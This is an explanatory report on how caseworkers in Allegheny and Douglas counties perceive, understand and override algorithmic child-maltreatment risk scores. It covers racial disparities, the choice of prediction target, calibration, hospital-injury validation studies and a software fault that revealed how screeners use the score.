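Some researchers think this debate gives bias too much weight. An estimated 53 percent of Black children and 28 percent of white children experience a child protection investigation by age 18, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023). The blog describes an article in which 13 researchers asked whether such gaps are larger than differences in poverty and other social problems would predict.

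Prejudiced callers can cause needless investigations, so a 2011 study by Brett Drake, a social work researcher, and colleagues looked for measures of children's wellbeing that callers and caseworkers cannot influence. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the study found that the national racial gap in confirmed child abuse was much like the gaps in infant deaths, premature births and low birth weight. Drake and colleagues concluded that the same hardships probably cause all of these gaps.

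Poverty is the most likely of those hardships. Salimi-Jazi and colleagues cite estimates that children in economically insecure families experience three to nine times as much maltreatment as other children. Poverty also seems to cause maltreatment, judging by studies of tax credits, minimum wages and child support payments that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Some research that adjusts for income finds that the racial gaps in referrals and placements shrink or reverse. *Understanding Black-White Disparities in Illinois Child Welfare* (2026) offers a socioeconomic explanation for the disparities in that state, using census tract data.

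The main reply is that adjusting for poverty can hide discrimination that works through poverty. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues used national records from 2008 to 2020 to compare investigated children with the same potential for maltreatment. They found a racial gap in placement 42 percent larger than the one they got by adjusting for observable traits. The gap shrank over the period, mainly because agencies placed fewer of the higher-risk Black children. In a later version, Baron and colleagues report that the racial makeup of a state's caseworkers helps predict the size of its gap, which would be surprising if need explained the whole gap.

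Researchers also disagree about whether maltreatment itself differs by race. Salimi-Jazi and colleagues cite three analyses that found no racial difference in the National Incidence Study, a survey that estimates how much maltreatment occurs. Rittenhouse and colleagues read the more recent research as showing significant differences. Comparing the racial gaps in abuse and infant deaths also has a weakness, because the gaps can be the same size for different reasons. Discrimination in medical care, for example, may contribute to the gap in infant deaths.

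Much of the dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions. Drake and colleagues ask why so many more Black children come to the system's attention, while Baron and colleagues ask how workers treat children after someone has called. Need could explain most of the racial gap in who comes to the system's attention, and discrimination could explain much of the gap in how workers treat children afterward.

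Greater need and biased reporting can occur together. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 white children and 50 of every 1,000 Black children are in danger, and callers report all of them. Callers also wrongly report 20 safe white children and 35 safe Black children, which brings the totals to 40 and 85 reports. Real danger accounts for 30 of the 45 extra reports about Black children, so Drake and colleagues would be right that need explains most of the gap. The screeners would also be right that reporting is biased, because callers wrongly report 3.7 percent of safe Black children and 2 percent of safe white children.

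Nobody knows how much of the overrepresentation of Black children in Allegheny's referrals is due to greater need and how much is due to mistaken reports. If most of it is due to need, a screener who discounts reports about Black families will often miss a child in danger.

### Do workers see their own part?

Some workers acknowledged having personal biases. One screener told Cheng and colleagues, "I try to be conscious of my biases." But when workers explained why the score was skewed, they mostly pointed to callers, doctors and the criminal justice system. Cheng and colleagues do not report anyone saying that the office's own past decisions had shaped the score. The interview may have encouraged workers to attribute the skew to others, because they had just seen figures that made their own decisions look good.

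Workers can also see other people's bias more easily than their own. A screener can hear a caller's prejudice in a single conversation, or notice that a dentist never called. A gap like Michigan's means about five extra investigations for every 100 calls about Black children, and each of those decisions may look reasonable by itself. Because screeners rarely learn what happened to the families, they have little chance to discover they have been stricter with some families than with others.

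## Do workers think the score predicts the right thing?

Many of Allegheny County's hotline workers doubt that the score predicts what they need to know. The AFST ranks children by their chance of being placed in foster care within two years, while the workers are trying to find out whether a child is safe now. Some also object to using placement as the outcome to predict, because children enter foster care for reasons other than abuse and many children in danger never enter it.

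The model predicts placement, a recorded event, as a proxy for the harm people care about. This choice affects fairness because an agency may remove children more readily in one racial group than in another. The developers defend the choice with hospital records, which show that high scores are associated with real injuries. However, the records also show that the high-risk label is more weakly linked to injury among Black children than among others.

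### What call screeners look for

Hotline workers separate safety from risk. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues, "Safety is more immediate. And risk is even more long-term." A screener gave a dirty home as an example of a risk that does not put a child in immediate danger.

Another screener listed the safety concerns that would count in a decision: a child who feels unsafe, is likely to get hurt, is often home alone or has contact with a child molester, or a caregiver who is under the influence of drugs. Screeners also ask callers whether the home has furniture, food in the fridge and sheets on the children's beds. They ask about drugs, alcohol, mental health and domestic violence.

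Most of the screeners' questions are about the present. Cheng and colleagues point out that a child with no food in the house would starve in less than two years. Some answers also matter in the longer term, since a parent's drinking can harm a child for years, but the screeners were not trying to predict whether it would lead to a removal.

A child can be safe today and still be likely to enter foster care later. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that a teenager reported only for truancy can get a high score, though the supervisor did not think truancy put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. The AFST's prediction that this teenager is likely to enter foster care could still be correct, because the tool also uses records unrelated to school. Another supervisor worried that screeners would see a high score and assume the child was in immediate danger.

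### Objections to re-referral and placement

The AFST's first version predicted re-referral as well as placement. Cheng and colleagues counted the workers who objected to each target.

| Objection | Call screeners (of 9) | Supervisors (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referral does not necessarily indicate abuse or neglect | 5 | 2 |
| Some callers report families for no good reason | 3 | 1 |
| Placement is a poor stand-in for abuse or neglect | 4 | 1 |
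| Children often enter foster care without any concern about abuse or neglect | 2 | None reported |
| Placement is the wrong response for many families where there is such a concern | 1 | 1 |
| The agency's own involvement raises the chance of placement | 1 | None reported |

A second report about a family may have nothing to do with the first. One supervisor imagined a call about a mother smoking on the porch with her newborn, then a later call saying she had beaten her 10-year-old. Staff could have been right to screen out the first call even though someone reported the family again.

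Other callers use the hotline to retaliate. The researchers watched a screener review a referral involving a divorced couple who had reported each other three times. None of the reports had been substantiated.

Workers made these objections in July 2021, more than two years after the county had dropped the re-referral model for some of the same reasons. The objections still partly applied because past referrals remained an input to the placement model. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that parents in a custody battle can report each other so often that the tool eventually recommends an investigation, whatever the allegation.

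The objections to predicting placement apply to the current tool. One screener said that most placements result from conflict between parents and children, not abuse. In the screener's account, a child who does not want to live at home tells the police "I don't feel safe," the police take custody, and the court has to place the child somewhere. Cheng and colleagues did not check how many placements begin this way, and some of these children may be describing real abuse.

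Placement also misses some harm. If an agency helps a neglected child stay safely at home, the records show no placement, and a model trained on them will treat the case as if nothing had been wrong.

The screener who objected to the agency's own role said, "we're the only ones that can remove the children." The agency has that power in every referral, so the power alone does not explain why one family scores higher than another. The objection is stronger if the agency watches some families more closely than others. A caseworker who already visits a home has more chances to find a reason for removal, and the model will then give similar families higher scores. Coston and colleagues respond to a related worry by proposing to predict what would happen without an investigation.

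The same screener had understood that the tool was meant to find families who would otherwise slip through the cracks, but it kept flagging families who were "tripping on every single crack."

Caseworkers in Douglas County mostly complained about old history and missing context rather than about what the score predicts, and Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The counties may really differ. But interviewers in Allegheny asked workers what they thought of their tool, while the Douglas County recordings come from meetings about families, where workers had less reason to discuss what a score should predict.

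### The case for looking two years ahead

The county deliberately chose a longer-term prediction. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, it intended the score for cases where the call leaves a child's immediate or "long-arc" risk unclear. For example, a caller may mention only dirty clothes when the records show a long history of more serious concerns. A screener who already pays close attention to the allegation might learn more from a prediction based on that history than from a second opinion about the call.

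In 2018, a deputy director of the county's human services department said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation and that getting them to trust the score was "a process." Besides distrust, Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers thought predicting long-term risk was not their job, while others were open to considering it but did not know how. If a call sounds harmless but the score is 17, the screener has to decide how much weight to give a possible removal next year when there is no danger today.

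One screener did find the score useful for reports about dirty homes. In those cases, the screener was unsure whether the home was dangerous or just offended their own values, and thought the score could help correct for that bias.

### How a score can be calibrated and still mislead

A score can predict placement equally well for Black and white children and still overstate the danger to one group. Among children with a given score, let m be the share who are in danger at home. Let a be the share of endangered children whom the agency removes, and b the share of safe children whom it removes. The share who enter foster care is then

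p = a × m + b × (1 − m)

Solving for the share in danger gives

m = (p − b)/(a − b)

The score is calibrated for placement if p is the same for both groups at every score. But if a or b differs by race, m can differ too. In the made-up example below, the agency removes 80 percent of endangered children in each group but removes safe Black children almost twice as often as safe white children.

| Children with the same score | White children | Black children |
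|---|---|---|
| All children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In danger at home | 200 | 150 |
| In danger and removed (80%) | 160 | 120 |
| Safe at home | 800 | 850 |
| Safe but removed | 40 (5%) | 80 (9.4%) |
| Total removed | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

An analyst who has only placement records will see a placement rate of 20 percent in both groups and conclude that the score is calibrated. But 20 percent of the white children are in danger, compared with 15 percent of the Black children, so the score overstates the danger to Black children. A screener who treats the two groups' scores alike will investigate more safe Black families than safe white ones.

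The extra removals may instead involve children who are in danger. This would be closer to what Baron and colleagues found in Michigan, where the racial gap in investigators' decisions was largest among higher-risk children. Suppose the agency removes no safe children, but removes 80 percent of endangered Black children and only 50 percent of endangered white children. If 20 percent of each group were placed, then 25 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children were in danger. The main problem would then be that the score understates the danger to white children, and lowering Black families' scores would not protect those white children.

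*Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) uses the AFST's old re-referral model to illustrate how the choice of target can hurt one group more than another. It recommends a target that does not overrepresent any group relative to its share of actual risk. This is hard to do because no agency has a record of actual risk. In their report on the AFST's second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues likewise acknowledge a valid concern that the model may be predicting how the system responds to families rather than the underlying danger to children.

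### Do high scores go with real injuries?

The developers used hospital records because a child's injury does not depend on a decision by child welfare staff. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues studied 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016. They matched the county's records with those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children, and compared children in the top 5 percent of scores with those in the bottom half.

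The high-scoring children had emergency or inpatient visits for any injury at about three times the rate of the low-scoring children. They were nine times as likely to have a visit for an abuse-related injury and ten times as likely to have one for suicide or self-harm, according to AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, a news release from the developers' university. Even among the high-scoring children, at most about two in 100 had an abuse-related visit. As a placebo test, the researchers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no link with the score.

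Vaithianathan said in the release that the study settled the debate about using removal as a proxy for harm. The study gives good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. But most referrals that staff screen with the score are about neglect, and a child can go hungry or spend long hours alone without ever needing hospital treatment for an injury. The study also does not show whether a high score helps a screener judge if a child is safe on the day of the call.

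The link is weaker in the developers' test of the AFST's second version. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared referrals that met the high-risk protocol with all others, and counted only hospital visits after the referral. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two groups.

| Odds ratio for a later hospital visit, high-risk compared with other referrals | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
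|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abuse-related injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo test) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These ratios are probably smaller partly because the comparison is less extreme. The high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals rather than the top 5 percent of scores, and the comparison group included mid-range scores as well as low ones.

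For all three kinds of injury, the high-risk label is less closely linked to later visits among Black children. Vaithianathan said in the AUT release that the score was "particularly sensitive" to the risk facing white children and that agencies might be underprotecting them. A critic could reply that the label exaggerates the danger to Black children. The first explanation matches the version of the made-up example in which the agency leaves too many endangered white children at home, and the second matches the version in which it removes too many safe Black children.

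We can't tell from the odds ratios which explanation is right, or even whether the label means something different for each group. If 14 percent of high-risk children in both groups later had an injury, the label would be an equally good sign of injury for both. The odds ratios would still differ if 10 percent of the other Black children and 8 percent of the other non-Black children were injured. They would be about 1.5 for Black children and 1.9 for non-Black children, close to the real figures for any injury. A better test of fairness would compare how often Black and white children with the same score are injured.

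In the placebo test, Vaithianathan and colleagues found no strong link between the score and cancer overall, but among non-Black children the link was statistically significant and slightly larger than the one for abuse-related injuries. High-scoring children in this group may be sicker, or more likely to use this hospital, for reasons unrelated to maltreatment. That could explain some of the apparent racial difference in how well the score identifies injuries.

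Salimi-Jazi and colleagues found racial differences in when hospitals suspect abuse, so abuse diagnoses are not a neutral measure either. Mistaken suspicions could weaken the link between the score and recorded abuse among Black children, but they are less likely to explain the similar gap for injuries of any kind.

### Should an agency use the most accurate tool?

In their ethical review before the AFST launched, Dare and Gambrill found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool available, because a more accurate tool labels fewer safe families as high-risk and misses fewer children in danger. Allegheny County DHS agreed, and cited the tool's accuracy as a reason to adopt it.

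This argument depends on what the tool is accurate at predicting. Developers and researchers have mostly measured the AFST's accuracy by how well it predicts placement and re-referral. Cheng and colleagues found that the score predicted those outcomes better than workers' decisions did, but workers were not trying to predict them. The researchers compare this to judging workers on "a game that they are not playing." In the first made-up example, a tool that perfectly identified endangered children would look less accurate than one that had also learned which safe children the agency tends to remove.

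Dare and Gambrill acknowledged that a family's history with child protection could lead the AFST to overstate the family's risk. They contrasted this with policing, where past stops can simply lead to more stops. The contrast is weaker than they suggested, because an investigation also adds to a family's child welfare records and can raise its score the next time someone reports the family. They approved the tool on conditions that included staff training, continued monitoring, effective services and enough money to provide them.

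In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS said it might show screeners several scores for different outcomes instead of one. A screener could then see, for example, that a teenager has a high chance of placement but a low chance of serious injury. Each score would still predict a recorded event, and the county would have to decide which scores should trigger a default decision.

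## How much do workers know about how the score is made?

Most hotline workers know little about how the computer calculates a family's score. Few of the 13 workers interviewed in Allegheny County in July 2021 remembered being told which records the AFST uses or how much each one counts. Douglas County gave its caseworkers more training, but some still did not know what went into the score. Workers in both counties guessed, and their guesses were often good. But a worker can predict a score well and still be wrong about what produced it, so workers' explanations of why the score seems biased may also be wrong.

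### Training in the two counties

Kawakami and colleagues report that six of the Allegheny workers said they had received basic training several years earlier on how to run the tool and view the result. The screen shows only a number or a protocol notice, without an explanation. During one visit, a screener asked the interviewer what information the AFST used.

The county deliberately withheld the details from workers because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood the model would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Yet Allegheny County DHS publishes its methodology reports, evaluations and ethical review online, including a list of inputs for the second version. A reader can learn more about the AFST from these documents than screeners learned in training.

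Some evidence supports the county's worry. One worker who believed the type of allegation affected the score did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, if that would raise the score unfairly. But workers who knew little about the tool experimented with it anyway, and some distrusted it because they could not make sense of its results. One compared using it to "religious faith." Kawakami and colleagues doubt that secrecy achieved what the county wanted.

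In Douglas County, all staff who screened referrals attended a three-hour session before the tool launched in 2019. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* that the session included a brief overview of how they built the model and how well it predicts. Much of the session covered policy and practice, including mock RED team meetings about real referrals with identifying details removed. Trainers told staff that the score summarized a family's history, did not reflect the current allegations and did not require any particular decision. About three months before the launch, some staff also tried the score on recent referrals and then learned what happened to those families.

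Eiermann and colleagues found from their recordings of RED team meetings that the training did not cover the technical details. Someone in the room could usually explain what the scores meant, but some caseworkers did not know which records the model used. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. Others said the materials reminded them of graduate school, where students read only the introduction, results and discussion of a paper. The researchers published their study in 2026 but began recording soon after the tool's launch, so caseworkers may know more about it now.

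Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, found similar problems at two unnamed county agencies. They interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders, then checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people, including developers and evaluators of the tools. Practitioners said limited understanding of the tool was one of the main barriers to using it.

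### Guessing the score

Allegheny's call screeners made a game of guessing the score. After looking up a family's history, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be," as one put it. Douglas County's caseworkers also guessed scores. One guessed 8, asked whether the family had much history, and stayed with 8 after hearing that it did not.

Some Allegheny workers also ran simple experiments. To see how much a relative's records mattered, a worker might run the score without that person, then again with them. This test can mislead because the tool shows only the highest score among the children. For example, leaving out a father might lower the younger child's score from 14 to 10 while the older child's stays at 16. The tool would show 16 both times, so the worker might wrongly conclude that the father's records do not matter.

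Other results made no sense to workers. One supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the information. A screener said that staff could "constantly get into a place where we're assuming" that a particular factor explained a score.

Kawakami and colleagues found that workers often predicted scores accurately. But guessing scores is a poor way to learn what causes them, because many of the details in a family's records are correlated. If parents with criminal records also tend to have long child welfare histories, a worker who predicts a high score whenever a parent has a criminal record will usually be right, even if the model ignores criminal records.

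### How accurate were their theories?

The table compares workers' main theories with the developers' reports and with Kawakami and colleagues' own check of the AFST.

| What workers believed | How it compares with the documentation |
|---|---|
| Allegheny: repeated referrals raise the score | Right |
| Allegheny: younger children get higher scores | Largely right |
| Allegheny: more people on a report means a higher score | Partly right: more parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
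| Allegheny: the current allegation has no effect | Out of date since late 2018 |
| Douglas: parents' criminal records raise the score | Wrong |
| Douglas: the current allegation has no effect | Right |

The theory about the number of people may be more accurate than it seems, because the highest-child rule can raise a large family's score even if each extra child slightly lowers the model's predictions. A screener could correctly notice that large families tend to score high but misunderstand how the model works.

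It is also unclear which version of the AFST some of these checks describe. Kawakami and colleagues mention weights for substance abuse and neurotic disorders, but Vaithianathan and colleagues left diagnoses out of the second version, keeping only whether people had used behavioral health services and how recently. Some of the weights, perhaps including the one for the number of children, may therefore come from the first version. Screeners' trouble matching the documents to the tool in use is not surprising if researchers had it too.

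Caseworkers in Douglas County mistakenly thought the score counted parents' criminal records. The mistake was understandable because they reviewed parents' court records alongside the family's child welfare history before seeing the score, and called both "priors." One caseworker expected a "pretty high" score because of a parent's criminal history. The model left out adult criminal history but included active court cases and juvenile justice cases for each person on the referral, so a parent's record as a teenager could count.

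### Does the current allegation count?

Workers in both counties said that the score ignores what the caller has just reported, but whether they were right depends on which tool they used and when.

The first version of the AFST, in use until late 2018, did not use allegations. The second sorts the current allegation into 14 broad categories, such as truancy, neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and also counts some types of past allegations. It does not use the details, so a report that a parent left a toddler alone for ten minutes and a report of two days could both count as neglect.

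By July 2021, Allegheny workers who thought the allegation had no effect on the score were wrong. Two interviewed workers knew that the type of allegation affected the score, while three were unsure or thought it made little difference. Another told the researchers that it had no effect, then saw a score rise after new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse were added to an existing case. Some workers may have learned about the tool when the first version was in use and never heard about the change.

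The workers who thought the allegation made little difference to the score may have been right. The developers' report on the second version lists the allegation categories but not their weights, which the county provides on request. Kawakami and colleagues could not tell how accurately workers judged the size of any input's effect.

Caseworkers in Douglas County were right that the first version of the Decision Aide did not use the current allegation. The model did use a few other facts from the current referral, mainly the number of people named and whether each was a victim, another child, a parent or an alleged perpetrator. Adding someone to a report could therefore change the score.

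### Right about a gap, wrong about its cause

Three Allegheny workers thought the AFST tended to give higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial and economic groups. Four were unsure whether it used race and income directly or other factors correlated with them.

The workers were right about the racial gap in scores, and the ACLU's audit also found it. But the model does not use race, so the gap must come from other inputs and from rules such as the highest-child rule.

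Income is less clear-cut. The county dropped its public-benefit records in late 2018, but the second version's inputs include whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth and a poverty rate, presumably for the area where the family lives. A worker who suspected that the tool used information about poverty was therefore partly right, even if they had the wrong records in mind.

Workers need to know what makes a score wrong to know which scores to doubt. Suppose a parent's old jail record adds two undeserved points to a family's score, and 60 of 100 families on benefits have such a record. A worker who thinks the benefits add the points, and mentally subtracts two from all 100 scores, will correct 60 and make the other 40 too low. Families with a jail record but no benefits will still score two points too high.

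Conversely, a worker who learns that the model leaves out race may decide that the score treats Black and white families alike, even though a racial gap remains.

### What workers wanted the tool to show them

During the same July 2021 visits, the researchers asked workers how the AFST could be more useful. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 of the 13 workers about ten possible additions or changes. Seven of the ideas came with sketches, but none was a working tool. Busy workers did not see every idea, so the counts for each idea are small. The interviews show what workers expected to find helpful, which may not be what would improve their decisions.

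| Idea | Workers who thought it would help at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove facts and people, and see how the score changes | 8 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea would let workers correct the score as well as understand it. Workers said the rules made them include dead relatives and others with no active part in the child's life. One supervisor wanted to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and is now "a productive citizen." The second version's list of inputs covers parents' jail time in the past three years, and a jail stay as old as this father's counts only if he is the alleged perpetrator. A tool that let the supervisor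 remove the old record would have made these limits clear.

It would also make a preferred score easier to get, which the county feared. Kawakami and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers changed their entries in another assessment tool to regain control over decisions. The Allegheny workers suggested safeguards. Two screeners wanted supervisors to see both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor wanted workers to explain each change in writing.

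Workers also wanted more than a list of reasons. One sketch showed that a referral was the mother's fourth, and a screener asked what the earlier reports had been about, since all four could be about the same incident. All seven workers who saw that sketch said its value would depend on how much detail it gave. Some also wanted explanations they could use to justify to colleagues why they disagreed with the score.

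Workers were less interested in seeing how uncertain the score was. The researchers drew a curve over the scale to show a range of possible scores. Two workers said it would not change their decisions because they distrusted the tool for other reasons, and two said they would look only at the peak. Workers responded better to a warning that a case was unusual. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioral health problems who had received treatment in another county. The AFST gave a low score, apparently because it lacked those records, and staff screened the referral in anyway.

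The strongest objections were to showing similar past cases. "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case," one supervisor said. This objection applies to the score itself as well as the display, because any statistical score relies on what happened to families with similar records. A better explanation might therefore make some workers trust the score less, because it would show them that the score depends on comparisons they reject.

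One screener in the interviews seemed to think the AFST predicted whether a family would use public services, and objected that getting mental health care is "not necessarily a bad thing." But every version since the first has predicted only removal from home, as the county notes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The screener could still fairly object to using mental health care as an input to the prediction.

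### Should the tool show information about race?

None of the ten ideas involved showing a family's race or the racial gap in scores, so we don't know whether the workers would want either. Bias came up in other ways. Four workers worried that showing similar past cases could repeat the biases in earlier decisions. A supervisor wanted to know how much weight the tool gave to public assistance, compared with an income of more than $100,000. Two screeners at first worried that they might introduce bias by choosing what to leave out of a score. Some workers thought that feedback on past decisions could help them notice their own biases.

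Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the Douglas County tool, recommended telling call screeners that the score might be less sensitive to severe harm among Black children. In data from the Denver area, children who had at some point scored 17 or higher were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving a death or near-death. The figure was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children. These cases are rare, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The main training points in the developers' report do not include the warning.

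A caseworker would have trouble knowing how to use this finding, because the weaker link could mean either that high-scoring Black children are in less danger than their scores suggest or that low-scoring Black children are in more. The developers also found that Black children made up 20 percent of the referrals linked to a later death, but only 11 percent of those with no later critical incident. This somewhat supports the idea that the score misses danger to Black children. A caseworker who had heard only that the score was biased against Black families might discount their high scores, but that would not help Black children who are in danger despite low scores.

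## When workers doubt the score, do they depart from it?

Workers often depart from scores they doubt, especially when disagreeing is easy. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers almost never changed a decision because of the score. Hotline staff in Allegheny County also disregarded many scores, including some that were wrong because of a software fault. But they followed the tool more closely when a high score set the default decision, and some said they had gone against their own judgment because managers were tracking overrides.

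### How Douglas County's caseworkers used the score

Douglas County recorded 52 of its RED team meetings for Eiermann and colleagues. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Only some of these referrals went to teams with access to the score, and the researchers do not report how many.

Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. Caseworkers first looked up the family's past contact with child welfare and the courts, then read the new report, then discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score were supposed to open it only after this discussion and then weigh it in their final decision. By then, most caseworkers already had an opinion, and many had stated it in front of their colleagues.

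When the score matched the team's opinion, caseworkers briefly acknowledged it and moved on to the next referral. One said that a low score alongside a decision to screen out "is nice." Another said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good."

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, so it opened the score, found an 8, and was as unsure as before. A caseworker on a different referral called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Another called mid-range scores "useless." Teams must screen each referral in or out, and a score of 12 does not clearly favor either.

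The screen also showed how often children at each score later entered foster care, which gave workers a way to interpret these scores. A team could have decided, for example, to investigate any family with more than a 10 percent chance of placement, but Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone reason this way. Caseworkers may have looked only at the large number on the dial, or noticed that the percentages barely change in the middle of the scale.

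Caseworkers discussed the score most when they disagreed with it, and they usually explained why they thought it was wrong rather than reconsidering. One team screened out a suspected neglect referral with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score didn't account for the details of the report: nothing suggested that the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, and he had eventually made it home from school. In four other cases, teams defended screening out a referral by noting that social workers were already in contact with the family or that someone had referred the parents to a substance abuse counselor. One caseworker admitted being surprised by a score but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

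The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously, since nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, a team was going to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two referrals.

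Both changes were toward investigating. This fits the county's randomized trial, in which access to the score made teams slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals.

Eiermann and colleagues also checked whether teams screened in high-scoring referrals more often than low-scoring ones. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log odds of screening in = α + β × score

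If β is positive, a higher score goes with a higher chance of investigation. The estimate of β was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72, so there was no sign of a relationship. However, the estimate is imprecise. A true β of 0.06 would be at the edge of the range consistent with the data, and it would make the odds of investigation about 1.8 times as high for a family with a score of 15 as for a family with a score of 5.

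The researchers took this result as confirmation that the scores did not lead caseworkers to reconsider. Caseworkers and the model both look at a family's history, so their judgments could agree even if nobody opened the score. That happened in Allegheny, where staff screened in high-scoring families more often even before the county had a tool to show them the score. The lack of this pattern in Douglas County may also mean that caseworkers there were judging something quite different from the chance of placement.

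### Are the criticisms just excuses?

The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision, so caseworkers who criticized the score may have been looking for reasons to keep a decision they had already made. If a long history inflates the score, as they argued, then a team that planned to investigate a family with many past reports should have distrusted a score of 20 too. Some caseworkers also blamed records that the tool did not use. Accepting a contrary score is presumably harder after arguing the opposite to colleagues.

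But there is also evidence that caseworkers meant what they said. Before they saw the score, many described how the tool tended to score families. They consistently guessed that a family with a long history would get a high score, so they had not invented this theory to explain away an unwelcome result. They also applied it both to scores they thought were too high and to scores they thought were too low. One caseworker thought a score was too low because the family's only past record was a drunk-driving charge, while the real worry was a recent divorce that might have set off a parent's drinking and drug use.

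Workers were right in their main criticism, that the Decision Aide did not use the current allegations. A team that has just read about a child's injury knows something important that the score leaves out, so it can reasonably keep to its decision. Caseworkers also had little reason to spend time on a flaw that would not affect the outcome.

We can't tell from the transcripts how much of the criticism was an excuse, because teams always saw the score after they had discussed the case. Researchers could learn more by asking caseworkers, before showing them a family's score, how much they would trust it.

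The recordings also come from one county and were made soon after it introduced the tool. Caseworkers knew they were being taped ("this is why they're watching us," one said), but they didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out. The county has since updated the Decision Aide, and it screened in 8 to 10 percent fewer referrals by 2025 than in 2020 as it tried to address the over-reporting of families of color, so caseworkers may use the score differently now.

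### What a software fault revealed in Allegheny

In Allegheny County, a software fault let researchers check whether workers were right to depart from the score. Until February 2019, the system sometimes used the wrong information when it calculated a score during a call, most often reading a zero where the family's records contained another value. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's Data Warehouse.

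Suppose a mother has six past referrals and the software counts none of them. The screener sees a score of 9 instead of the 15 the model would have given with the right information. A screener who relies on the score instead of reading the records, which show the six referrals, will underestimate the risk.

The county later recalculated the scores with the right information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these corrected scores with the ones screeners had seen. They studied referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, except those that the law required staff to investigate. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right. The fault also put the "mandatory screen-in" label, meant for the highest scores, on some referrals that should not have had it and left it off some that should have.

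| Referrals in Allegheny, August 2016 to December 2017 | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Screen showed 11 to 15, but the corrected score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, and the corrected score was the same or lower | About 30% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Staff investigated the families in the first row, whose scores were too low, about twice as often as those in the second. If staff had simply followed the score, the two rates would be the same. Overall, their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores they had seen. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened cases for more than half of the screened-in families in the first row but only 15 percent of those in the second. This suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile.

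Screeners probably reached their own view of the family by reading the records and listening to the caller, as they had done before 2016, without noticing that the scores were wrong. This still protects children from a faulty score, but only if workers have the records and the time to read them. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether showing workers the reasons for a score would have exposed the fault or discouraged them from checking the records.

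The same researchers carried out a fuller analysis in 2022, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that the fault was not random, because a referral's records partly predicted whether its score would be wrong. Families whose scores were too low might therefore have differed from others in ways that would have worried a screener anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared referrals with the same corrected score, similar allegations and the same screener. Those whose displayed score was too low still had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in and, once screened in, about 2.8 times the odds of leading to a new or reopened case. These families seem to have been in more trouble than even the corrected scores showed, and the staff's decisions reflected it.

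Staff may have been worse at resisting a mistaken mandatory label. In the first analysis, they screened in 57 percent of referrals with a mistaken label, compared with 66 percent of all labeled referrals, which suggests that they recognized some of the mistakes. The second analysis compared mistakenly labeled referrals with similar ones that had no label. The labeled referrals were more likely to be screened in and possibly less likely to lead to a case. Staff can reject a mistaken label more often than a correct one and still be influenced by it. But the second analysis included only 41 mistakenly labeled referrals, and the effect on screening was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

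These studies do not show whether workers are right that the score is unfair. They treat the corrected score as the right answer, while workers who think the tool puts too much weight on old records object to that score too. Because of the fault, the studies tested whether staff could cope with missing information about a family. But when workers object that placement is the wrong thing to predict, or that an old jail record should not count, the information is usually accurate and they are disputing what it means.

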